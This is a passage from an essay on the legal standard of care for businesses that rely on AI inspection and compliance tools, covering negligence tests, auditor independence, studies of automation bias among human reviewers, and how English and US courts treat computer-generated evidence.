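The FDA's demand that a person clear every AI output has advantages. It makes clear who was responsible, and an inspector can easily check whether the company complied. It also prevents what happened at Purolea, where the company produced drugs according to documents that nobody had properly reviewed.

Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues for a more flexible standard in *The diligent use of AI systems*. He starts from the principle in Belgian civil law that taking a risk is careless only if the risk is abnormal. Every AI system will sometimes be wrong, so using a tool is not careless just because the user knows it could cause harm. Whether it is careless depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, the user's expertise and the precautions available. He thinks a lawyer who does not fully verify an AI review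 of documents takes a more acceptable risk than a doctor who does not verify an AI reading of a brain scan, though the lawyer may still be careless.

He draws partly on a formula from a 1947 American case, *United States v Carroll Towing*. Under this formula, a person is careless if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The formula works best if the loss includes only what the precaution would prevent. Suppose an AI tool lets through ten mislabelled packets a year, and each causes an average loss of £3,000. A barcode scanner that costs £5,000 a year and catches eight of them prevents £24,000 of losses, so the factory should buy it. Paying inspectors £500,000 a year to catch all ten would prevent at most £30,000 of losses.

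The formula is less useful when a mislabelled packet could kill someone, because the answer then depends on the price put on a life. Herbosch accepts that cost is not decisive and that injuries to people are inherently worse than damage to property. British workplace safety law also gives safety extra weight. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer has had to show that the cost of a precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk to justify omitting it.

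Herbosch also suggests that, since delegating a task to a qualified person is usually careful enough, delegating it to a tool that outperforms the average qualified person may be equally careful. This is persuasive for ordinary errors, but two tools with the same average performance can fail in very different ways, and he acknowledges that AI sometimes makes mistakes so obvious that a person would be unlikely to make them. The argument is also weaker under the due diligence defence. A factory that left out a cheap additional check is not excused because its classifier beats the average inspector, since it has to prove that it took *all* reasonable precautions.

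For a one-off document, the two approaches give the same answer. Suppose an AI agent writes the master record for a cough syrup and gives the wrong quantity of one ingredient. If the factory makes 200 batches from that record, the mistake affects all 200. A qualified chemist could check the record in an afternoon, so even the most relaxed reading of "proportionate" would require the check. The chemist should start from the regulations and the recipe, not the agent's draft, to have a chance of noticing what the agent left out.

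If a camera checks 200 packets a minute on a production line, a person reviewing every image has 0.3 seconds for each, which is too little time to read a label. The company would collect 96,000 approvals in an eight-hour shift but learn hardly anything beyond the tool's own results. If the tool instead refers one packet in 100 to a person, the reviewer has 30 seconds for each, but this helps only if the tool refers the packets it is likely to get wrong. The factory still needs to test for faulty packets that the tool passes with high confidence. The court in *Golden Wonder* accepted checks on a sample for much the same practical reason.

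Between these extremes, the number of documents matters. A construction company might use a language model to write 40 risk assessments a week. At half an hour each, reading them would take 20 hours, or about half of one person's job. That workload is hard to call unreasonable when the documents protect people working at height. A software company that produced 4,000 a week for its customers would need about 50 full-time reviewers to read them all. Instead, it could have experts approve the templates and the list of hazards, test the model on difficult sites, and review every assessment for the most dangerous work. The customers, who know their own sites, would still have to read the assessments they used.

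The FDA's own rules offer a way to reconcile the approaches. Process validation, the step Purolea missed, shows that a process works when nobody can test every item. The sterilisation evidence missing in *Medpro* would have served the same purpose. The FDA also allows a manufacturer to rely on a supplier's test results if the manufacturer periodically checks that the supplier is reliable. By the same reasoning, a person would need to approve the specification, rejection threshold and test results for a camera on a packing line, but not each image. A mistake in any of those three would be repeated thousands of times.

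The FDA may not accept this from an American drug manufacturer. The words "any output" are wide enough to include a pass or fail result for a single packet, even though the FDA's examples were procedures and specifications. The manufacturer would be wise to ask the agency before letting an AI tool release products without a person's approval. A food factory in England or Canada can more easily argue for checks on the system, because the general due diligence defence does not prescribe a method.

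### Whether better tools raise the standard of care

A business may also be criticised for not using AI. The UKJT concluded that a professional can be negligent for not using AI if a reasonable member of the profession would have used it. Its example, quoted by Legal Futures, is a solicitor in the Business and Property Courts who does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. The Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, has similarly said that doctors may be as liable for not using an AI tool that helps diagnose skin cancer as for using it wrongly (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*).

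This does not amount to a general duty to use AI. The law firm Cripps argues in *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* that, at least for now, a professional is unlikely to be negligent simply for not using an AI tool. The question is whether a competent colleague would have used it for that client. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that, under the usual English test, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts and that withstands logical analysis. Professionals who don't use AI therefore have some protection if their profession has been slow to adopt it.

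Following industry practice gives a business less protection under the due diligence defence. Suppose a bakery's staff check labels by eye and miss 5% of the incorrect ones, while a tool costing £50 a month misses 1% in tests on similar labels. If a customer has an allergic reaction, the prosecutor could argue that using the tool was a reasonable precaution the bakery failed to take. The bakery would have a good answer if it had tried the tool and found it worked badly on handwritten labels, or if the tool only became available after the offence.

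The same reasoning applies to a business that already uses AI. Herbosch considers it less careful to use a less accurate system when a more accurate one is available, but accepts that at some point the cost of a small improvement becomes unreasonable. Each replacement would also need testing before the business could rely on it. But if a free update halves the miss rate for undeclared peanuts, a factory that doesn't install it for a year will need a good reason, such as tests in which the new version missed something the old one caught.

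## Studies of auditors and of people who review AI output

When the FDA asked Purolea to have a person clear every output of its AI agents, it assumed that the person would catch the mistakes. Courts make a similar assumption when they treat an audit as evidence of care. Researchers have measured how often auditors and reviewers notice or report problems. People caught more than 90% of errors in some experiments and less than a third in others, so a business cannot assume that a human check is effective.

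### Who pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in India, has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. In the system the researchers studied, each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. The rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

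Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the factories no longer chose or paid them. The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The researchers made four changes for the rest:

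- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed fee of about $900 in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more, and the least accurate earned less.

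Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 84.5% of readings there as within the legal limits, but the back-checks found only 55.7% within them. For one pollutant, fine particles from boilers, 73% of the audit readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors seem to have chosen figures that would satisfy the regulator without attracting attention.

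Part of the gap may instead be because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, whereas the back-checks were unannounced. But plants reported paying about $480 for an audit, and a proper one at a textile factory would have cost roughly $800, which suggests that auditors often skipped measurements altogether.

The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to about five. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

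Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator rarely used its harshest penalties against plants slightly over a limit, but it threatened to close or cut off power to most plants at more than ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to accurate audits mainly when they expected a serious penalty. The size of the average effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

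The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonuses and the back-checks each helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, and auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate even at plants under the old system.

An AI vendor that chooses and pays the laboratory testing its tool has the same influence as the factories in Gujarat. A buyer could commission its own test or pay someone else to repeat a fifth of the vendor's tests. It should also be wary if every report puts the tool just inside the error rate promised in the contract. The experiment is good evidence that professional qualifications and the threat of losing a licence may not be enough to prevent false reports. It concerned one audit market in one Indian state, so it does not show that 29% of laboratory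 reports elsewhere are false.

### Jensen Farms

In July 2011, a private auditor gave the packing facility at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100 and a "superior" rating. A few weeks later, doctors began seeing patients infected with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, from the farm's cantaloupes. According to Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny*, the outbreak infected 146 people in 28 states, and 30 of them died.

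Staff of the US House Committee on Energy and Commerce investigated Jensen Farms. Just Food's *Jensen Farms ignored FDA guidelines* describes 13 samples of listeria from the farm's equipment and melons, dirty water pooling around the equipment, and machinery that was hard to clean. The auditor, Bio Food Safety, had noticed several major and minor deficiencies but still gave the farm a score of 96%. It said it deducted points for methods that conflicted with FDA regulations, but not for ignoring FDA guidance.

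The auditor had also advised the farm, whose owners bought a piece of used equipment partly on that advice. The FDA later named the equipment as a probable factor in the outbreak (CIDRAP News, *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*, 2012). An FDA official who briefed the committee called the auditor's double role "an inherent conflict of interest", according to the public radio station WRVO (2012).

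The reforms in Gujarat would have dealt with the conflict of interest but might not have changed the score. An independent auditor using the same score sheet could have ignored the same guidance and also awarded 96, and a back-check would then have confirmed that score. The test report on the toy tricycle in *Balding* had a similar gap.

A single score can also hide a serious fault among many minor successes, as it did for the Canadian company that scored 96% in an audit and had a worker on a roof without fall protection. A business that relies on an audit of its AI tool should therefore read the list of deficiencies as well as the score.

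### When doctors receive wrong AI advice

People who review AI output often lack the financial reason to misreport that auditors in Gujarat had, but they may trust the tool too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make a person doubt it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag. The effect seems to vary in size with the task, the design of the screen and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

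Many of the best measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
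|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experts did better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. False AI alarms cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers considered unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. But the study had only nine readers, and each percentage comes from 30 readings.

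Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors saw the original recommendations and scored 84.9% on average. The other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

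Wrong advice can do harm even when the tool is useful overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those figures, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 74% of the time to lower average accuracy. This is a strong argument for using such tools, but a court would care less about the average if a wrong answer had injured someone.

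People can also trust a tool too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. On a packing line, the equivalent mistake is to put a packet back on the belt after the tool has correctly rejected it.

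### Checking documents

Checking documents is closer to what many compliance staff do. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person sued does not respond. The court can then rule for the debt collector without a hearing, after checking that the papers meet over a dozen legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages, and the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

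Trained law students re-examined 188 cases that the court had approved, with three students checking each case independently. They found that 4% had defects that should have stopped the judgment. In one sample of 92 requests picked at random, six had such defects, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements studied.

The researchers then recruited 66 law students to review cases, some with a language model's recommendations and some without. The model marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the passages it relied on. Students had up to ten minutes per case, far longer than the court's attorneys had.

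Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. They caught 17 of 18 cases in which the sum requested did not match the original complaint, while students without it caught 11. The gap was smaller for defects that should have stopped the judgment, with students using the AI catching nine of 11 and the others catching eight. Students with the AI caught most of its mistakes but sometimes accepted an error that students working alone had avoided.

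These results support human review less than they first appear to, because the model alone was nearly as accurate as the students using it. Using the AI improved the students' work much more than their review improved its output. On whether the debt was too old to sue over, for example, the students scored 88% and the model 87%. The students did slightly better than the model on six of the seven requirements and slightly worse on the other, but the researchers did not show that the overall difference was more than chance.

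The experiment's website also recorded a requirement as satisfied if a student had not finished it in time. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but a safety check should hold back anything that nobody has finished checking.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment in which 2,784 people online checked greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. The researchers labelled each figure on screen as coming from an AI, but they had chosen the figures themselves and planted several kinds of error. Reviewers caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required applying the rules in the instructions, they caught only 31%.

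The 31% is the most worrying figure for a compliance check. A worker comparing a food label with a recipe will probably notice the misspelling "penuts", but may pass a label that lists casein without mentioning milk, because spotting that problem requires knowing that casein is a milk protein.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of reviewers made no measurable difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Reviewers who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. For allergen labels, that would be worse overall, because a missed error can do far more harm than a false alarm. A factory should make rejecting a packet as easy as passing it, and ask for the explanation later.

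### Measures that help people catch AI errors

Showing reviewers how far to trust each answer seems to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI used ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, but the 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be quite small. Because the traffic light also relied on AI, it would falsely reassure doctors if all the models missed the same error.

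Explanations have had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI. Those who saw only a diagnosis, or a ranked list of five possibilities, had smaller gains that could have been due to chance.

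The researchers concluded that reading the AI's reasoning helps doctors spot errors, but their figures only weakly support this. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its reasoning followed it 30% of the time, about the same as those who saw only a diagnosis (25% to 31%). Part of the advantage of showing the reasoning may have come from the AI's accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The clearest warning comes from the doctors who saw a ranked list, who accepted the AI's wrong first choice between 63% and 80% of the time.

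Inspection tools often explain a decision by highlighting the part of the picture that led to it. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, and its research included an experiment with photographs of real products from an electronics factory. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* describes two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Highlights made people faster, but their effect on errors depended heavily on whether the AI and its highlights were accurate. A misplaced highlight can draw attention away from the fault.

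Knowledge of the task may be a safer aid. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looking for defects in video games did significantly worse when the AI misjudged a defect. Giving them detailed information about what to look for partly offset this effect. A factory might do the same by keeping photographs of known faults beside the screen.

### AI inspection outside the laboratory

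Few published field studies cover AI inspection in food factories, other manufacturing or site safety, and even fewer follow a tool for months or compare it before and after an update. One of the closest substitutes is a study of security screening, *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It compared people with image-recognition software on 33,819 X-ray images from one inspection site. Of the 8,627 images that should have been rejected, people wrongly cleared 840 (9.7%) and the software 339 (3.9%), but the software also raised far more false alarms.

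If the site opened every bag that either the person or the software rejected, it would miss only those that both had cleared, at most 339. But it would also search many bags unnecessarily. Too many of these searches could teach staff to ignore the software, so the false alarm rate affects safety as well as speed.

The researchers worked for a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security and a technology company, so they had an interest in the results. About a quarter of the images called for a rejection, which is unusually high. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the usual share of real targets at airport baggage checks well below 1%.

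Huang and colleagues warn that detection software tends to do well only on images similar to those used to train it, so their comparison is a poor guide to performance after an update or a change of packaging.

### From a laboratory task to a factory shift

Participants in an experiment may care less than employees would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker or no evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies with strong effects used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed the wrong suggestions even though the task was familiar.

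Experiments also contain far more errors than a good production line. One group in Pakistan received AI advice that was wrong in half the cases, and four of the seven figures that counted in Beck's experiment were wrong. The glass classifier in the earlier example passed only about one faulty packet in every 100,000 it passed. At that rate, a worker who looked at 5,000 passed packets per shift would see a faulty one about once every 20 shifts.

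People are worse at finding rare things, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This effect would probably make the factory worker less reliable than someone in an experiment. Tiredness might too, since the doctors in Pakistan worked for 75 minutes and a factory shift lasts hours. But a worker who knows the product and would have to answer for a mistake may be more careful than a volunteer.

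These studies therefore cannot establish how often reviewers in a particular factory miss errors. A prosecutor could not use results from inexperienced radiologists to prove that a label checker overlooks 80% of the tool's errors. But the studies do make it hard for a business to argue that it could not have foreseen a reviewer trusting the tool too much. If its defence depends on that reviewer, the business needs evidence of how well the review worked in its own factory.

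### The miss rate of an unaided check

A business can fairly reply that the human check its AI tool replaced was never perfect. I-Connect007, a trade publication, cites a standard quality control handbook as saying that people who inspect every item find about 87% of the faults. It also gives error rates of 3% to 10% in the best conditions and 20% to 30% in poor ones. These are rules of thumb, and a defendant would need better evidence about its own inspectors. The court in Los Angeles shows that, in practice, review under time pressure can be even less accurate.

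Weak review can also be better than none. Suppose 1,000 faulty packets reach an inspection point. An unaided inspector who finds 87% of them misses 130. A tool that finds 95% misses 50. If a person then checks the packets the tool passed and catches just 30% of the faulty ones, 35 get through, which is 15 fewer than with the tool alone.

The result changes if the reviewer can also overrule the tool's alerts. The tool correctly rejected 950 packets. If the reviewer puts back 2% of those, 19 more faulty packets leave the factory, which exceeds the 15 the reviewer caught. The total rises to 54, slightly more than with the tool alone. People rejected a much larger share of correct advice, 45%, in *What is Human in Judgment?*, although that task was very different. A sensible rule would let one person reject a packet but require a second person to release one that the tool had rejected.

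### Approving every output, blind checks and planted faults

The experiments somewhat support having a person approve each output when there are few documents and the reviewer can quickly check each answer against its source. The law students had quotations from the file and several minutes per case. But Worledge and colleagues did not test the same tool without quotations, so they could not show how much the quotations helped. None of the experiments supports asking one person to approve thousands of pictures an hour.

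Adding a second person is a common remedy. If each inspector finds 70% of faults and they work independently, both will miss a fault 30% × 30% = 9% of the time, so together they find 91%. I-Connect007 gives a figure of 99.7% for inspecting everything three times, which is close to the result of the same calculation if each inspection finds 87% of faults. But people who know that somebody else is checking may try less hard.

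*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched for targets in images resembling mammograms. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one member inspecting the images after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither slacked, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they spent significantly less time searching. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone, and the second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than the first.

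Someone who reviews a packet that an AI tool has marked "pass" is in a similar position to the inspector who can see a colleague's marks. A factory could avoid this by having a worker inspect a random sample without seeing the tool's results, then comparing the worker's results with the tool's. Any disagreement would mean that one of them was wrong. However, Cymek studied pairs of people, so hiding an AI tool's results may not work equally well. A random sample would also contain very few faulty packets if faults are rare.

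Planting known faults helps reviewers stay alert when real ones are rare. Airport scanners insert fake images of weapons and other threats into pictures of luggage, which keeps screeners looking for things they would otherwise almost never see and lets their employer measure how many they catch. A factory could similarly mark some known faulty packets as passed by the tool and see whether the reviewer stops them. It would need to account for every planted packet afterwards so that none reached a customer. This tests the reviewer, while the challenge tests described earlier test the tool, so a business that relies on both should run both kinds of test.

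If a reviewer caught 40 of 60 planted faults in a month, the measured catch rate would be 67%, and the true rate would probably lie between about 54% and 77%. Sixty faults are therefore enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything. But the planted faults have to resemble the mistakes the tool makes. If all 60 packets had obvious misspellings, the test would be a poor measure of whether the reviewer would notice a missing allergen.

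## How courts treat evidence produced by computers

A business that has tested its AI tool carefully still has to prove this in court, because the accused must show that it took care. Much of its evidence will come from a computer, often the tool that failed. A log might show the time a camera scanned the packet (10:42), the version of the model that was running, and the result ("pass"). English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone gives them reason to doubt it. In the United States, a committee of judges and lawyers has drafted a rule that would require proof that AI evidence is reliable.

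### The English presumption

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

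In 1997 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended repealing the section without replacing it, and Parliament did so in 1999. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000 courts have applied a common law presumption that the computer was operating correctly at the time in question. If the other side shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on the evidence has to prove that it was.

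### What the Horizon prosecutions showed

Horizon was the accounting software in Post Office branches. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon. The software was faulty, but the Post Office maintained that it was "robust" until a group of subpostmasters proved otherwise in court in 2019. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions.

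Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the repeal of section 69 "fatal" for the subpostmasters and reports that the Post Office had argued for it. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted the presumption. Both accounts could be right, because the presumption means the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the computer worked, so it can affect a trial without anyone mentioning it.

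Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions, because a Post Office witness who sincerely believed that Horizon was robust could have said so in court. The subpostmasters needed a way to find the faults in a system they did not control.

A business that chose its own AI tool can usually prove what went wrong more easily than a subpostmaster could, because it can run test items through the tool whenever it likes. But if the vendor runs the model on its own servers and keeps the logs, the business may find it almost as hard as a subpostmaster did.

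### The position in late 2026

The Ministry of Justice asked in January 2025 whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device only records, such as photographs. Such a reform would cover a classifier's "pass" but not the picture of the packet. The ministry also wanted to exclude breathalyser readouts, so a fridge thermometer's reading would probably be excluded too.

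The call for evidence closed in April 2025. UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* records that early in 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to use the bill to bring back section 69. She later proposed a milder version, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

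She withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, understood that the minister preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. He said this would leave in place the "absurdity" of presuming that computers are reliable. He also cited a letter in which the minister wrote that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output, and that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered.

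New procedural rules could require a party to give notice of computer evidence or disclose more about it, but they may not be able to remove the presumption. In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that it could not use its rules to decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption is also part of the common law.

In September 2026 the ministry's page still showed no outcome from the call for evidence, and the government that issued it had left office. An English court would therefore still start from the presumption.

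### When the tool has just failed

Suppose a classifier passes a packet containing glass, a customer is injured, and the factory produces the log to show that it checked every packet. The presumption should help the factory prove that the log's times and counts are right, unless the prosecutor gives the court a reason to doubt them.

The presumption will not help much with the classification. The glass in the packet is a sign that the tool may not have been working correctly, so the factory would have to prove that it was. Even if the tool missed no more packets than the 0.5% its vendor had disclosed, the defence would still depend on whether 0.5% was low enough for glass and whether the factory had good reason to trust the figure, and the presumption does not establish either point.

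The presumption can also help the prosecution. If the log records an alert at 10:40 and no response until noon, the court can presume that the entry is right. A factory that believes the alert never appeared on the operator's screen would need evidence of a fault.

Abolishing the presumption would make it harder for businesses, as well as prosecutors, to rely on computer evidence. The explanatory statement for the first amendment mentioned only prosecutors, but the old section 69 applied "in any proceedings" to whichever side relied on the computer. Under that section, a business whose tool had failed could still have used its log by showing that the fault affected the classification but not the record of when the tool ran.

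Under section 31.3 of the Canada Evidence Act, which applies to federal prosecutions, a business offering its own electronic records normally needs some evidence that its computer was operating properly, or that any fault did not affect the records. The prosecution does not need that evidence to use records the business stored. Ontario is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence, but they are for civil cases, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

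### The test in proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling an expert witness to show that the expert's methods are reliable. The rule also covers an AI tool that the expert used. It does not clearly apply if the witness is a technician who pressed a button and printed the answer, as Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Under the draft revised in May 2026, a party offering AI output without an expert witness, where a person giving the same opinion would need to be an expert, would have to show that the output:

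- will help the judge or jury
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- is the product of reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, even if the expert did not testify at trial. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

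According to the draft's explanatory note, a judge should consider whether the training data was representative and whether anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case. The judge should also consider which records the system keeps and which it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system.

The rule would apply to defendants too. The law firm Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* gives the example of a defendant in a fraud trial who offers an AI-produced accounting report to rebut the government's theory. A factory that offered its classifier's "pass" to prove that a packet contained no glass would be using AI evidence in much the same way. But if the factory offered the classifier's log only to show that the operator saw "pass" and acted on it, it could argue that the rule did not apply,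 because it would not be asking the court to accept that the result was correct. That argument would be most useful where taking care is a defence or a ground for avoiding a penalty, and in American food prosecutions it often is neither.

### Evidence of usual performance and of the day

A business defending its tool will need evidence that the tool works in general and evidence of what it did on the occasion in question. The last two requirements of the draft treat these separately.

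Suppose a factory's tool caught all 299 faulty packets in a challenge test in January, so its miss rate is probably below 1%. In March a customer finds glass in a packet. The log shows that the camera lost its connection from 10:10 to 10:50 while the line kept running at 200 packets a minute. Nobody checked the 8,000 packets that went through in that time, and the January test is no defence if the packet with glass was among them.

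A complete log showing that the tool scanned every packet in March does not show that it could recognise glass, which is an equally serious gap. Test results mainly support the claim that the tool was a reasonable precaution, while the log and alert records mainly support the claim that the factory used it diligently.

### Objections to Rule 707 and its current status

The committee received 59 written comments on the version it published in August 2025. Three supported it without reservation, 27 called for changes and 27 opposed it.

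Most commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. WLF (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, pointed out that it would literally cover any computer printout. The revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and borrows a definition from a 2020 statute. But that definition includes any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set, which could still cover fairly simple software.

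The Department of Justice wants no rule. Its representative said that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already handle it. A federal public defender replied that defenders were already seeing this kind of evidence. She distinguished software that only copies the contents of a phone from an AI tool that uses them to infer relationships between people. The defenders' experience is a good reason not to dismiss the problem, but it comes from cases in which the prosecution offered the evidence, and a business offering its own logs faces different difficulties.

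Some wanted an expert in every case, while others thought good validation tests could be enough. The revised draft is a compromise, but under it a small business might pay more for an expert than it would in fines.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment yet and planned to discuss it with specialists in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

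A rival proposal, from an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, would treat an AI system's statement as hearsay (abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Courts generally exclude hearsay, a witness's report of what somebody else said, but admit it under many exceptions. Lord Arbuthnot has likewise argued in the House of Lords that evidence derived from a computer is hearsay (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (2026)).

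Rule 707 is therefore not law and may never be. The committee's questions are still a useful guide to what a sceptical judge in the United States, England or Canada might ask about an AI tool.

### Who has to explain an opaque model

It may be impossible to explain why a neural network passed a particular photograph. According to the note to Rule 707, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the system's method to be reliable. That party can overcome this problem with an expert who explains how the developers trained the system and cites validation studies with a low error rate.

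A similar approach makes sense for the due diligence defence. The business has to explain why it trusted the tool, and it can do this with test results even if no one can explain how the model works internally. A manager who only saw "pass" and "fail" cannot explain that trust, so the business needs a witness who ran the tests or understands them. The vendor's engineer may know most about the model, but would have an interest in blaming the customer's settings.

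A business also benefits from showing which part of the system failed, since the Petro-Canada ruling suggests that it may then have to defend only that part. Suppose the factory still has the photograph, which is sharp, and its records show that it was using the approved version of the model and the approved threshold. If the same version passes the photograph again, the model is the likely cause. The factory can then focus on defending how it chose and tested the model.

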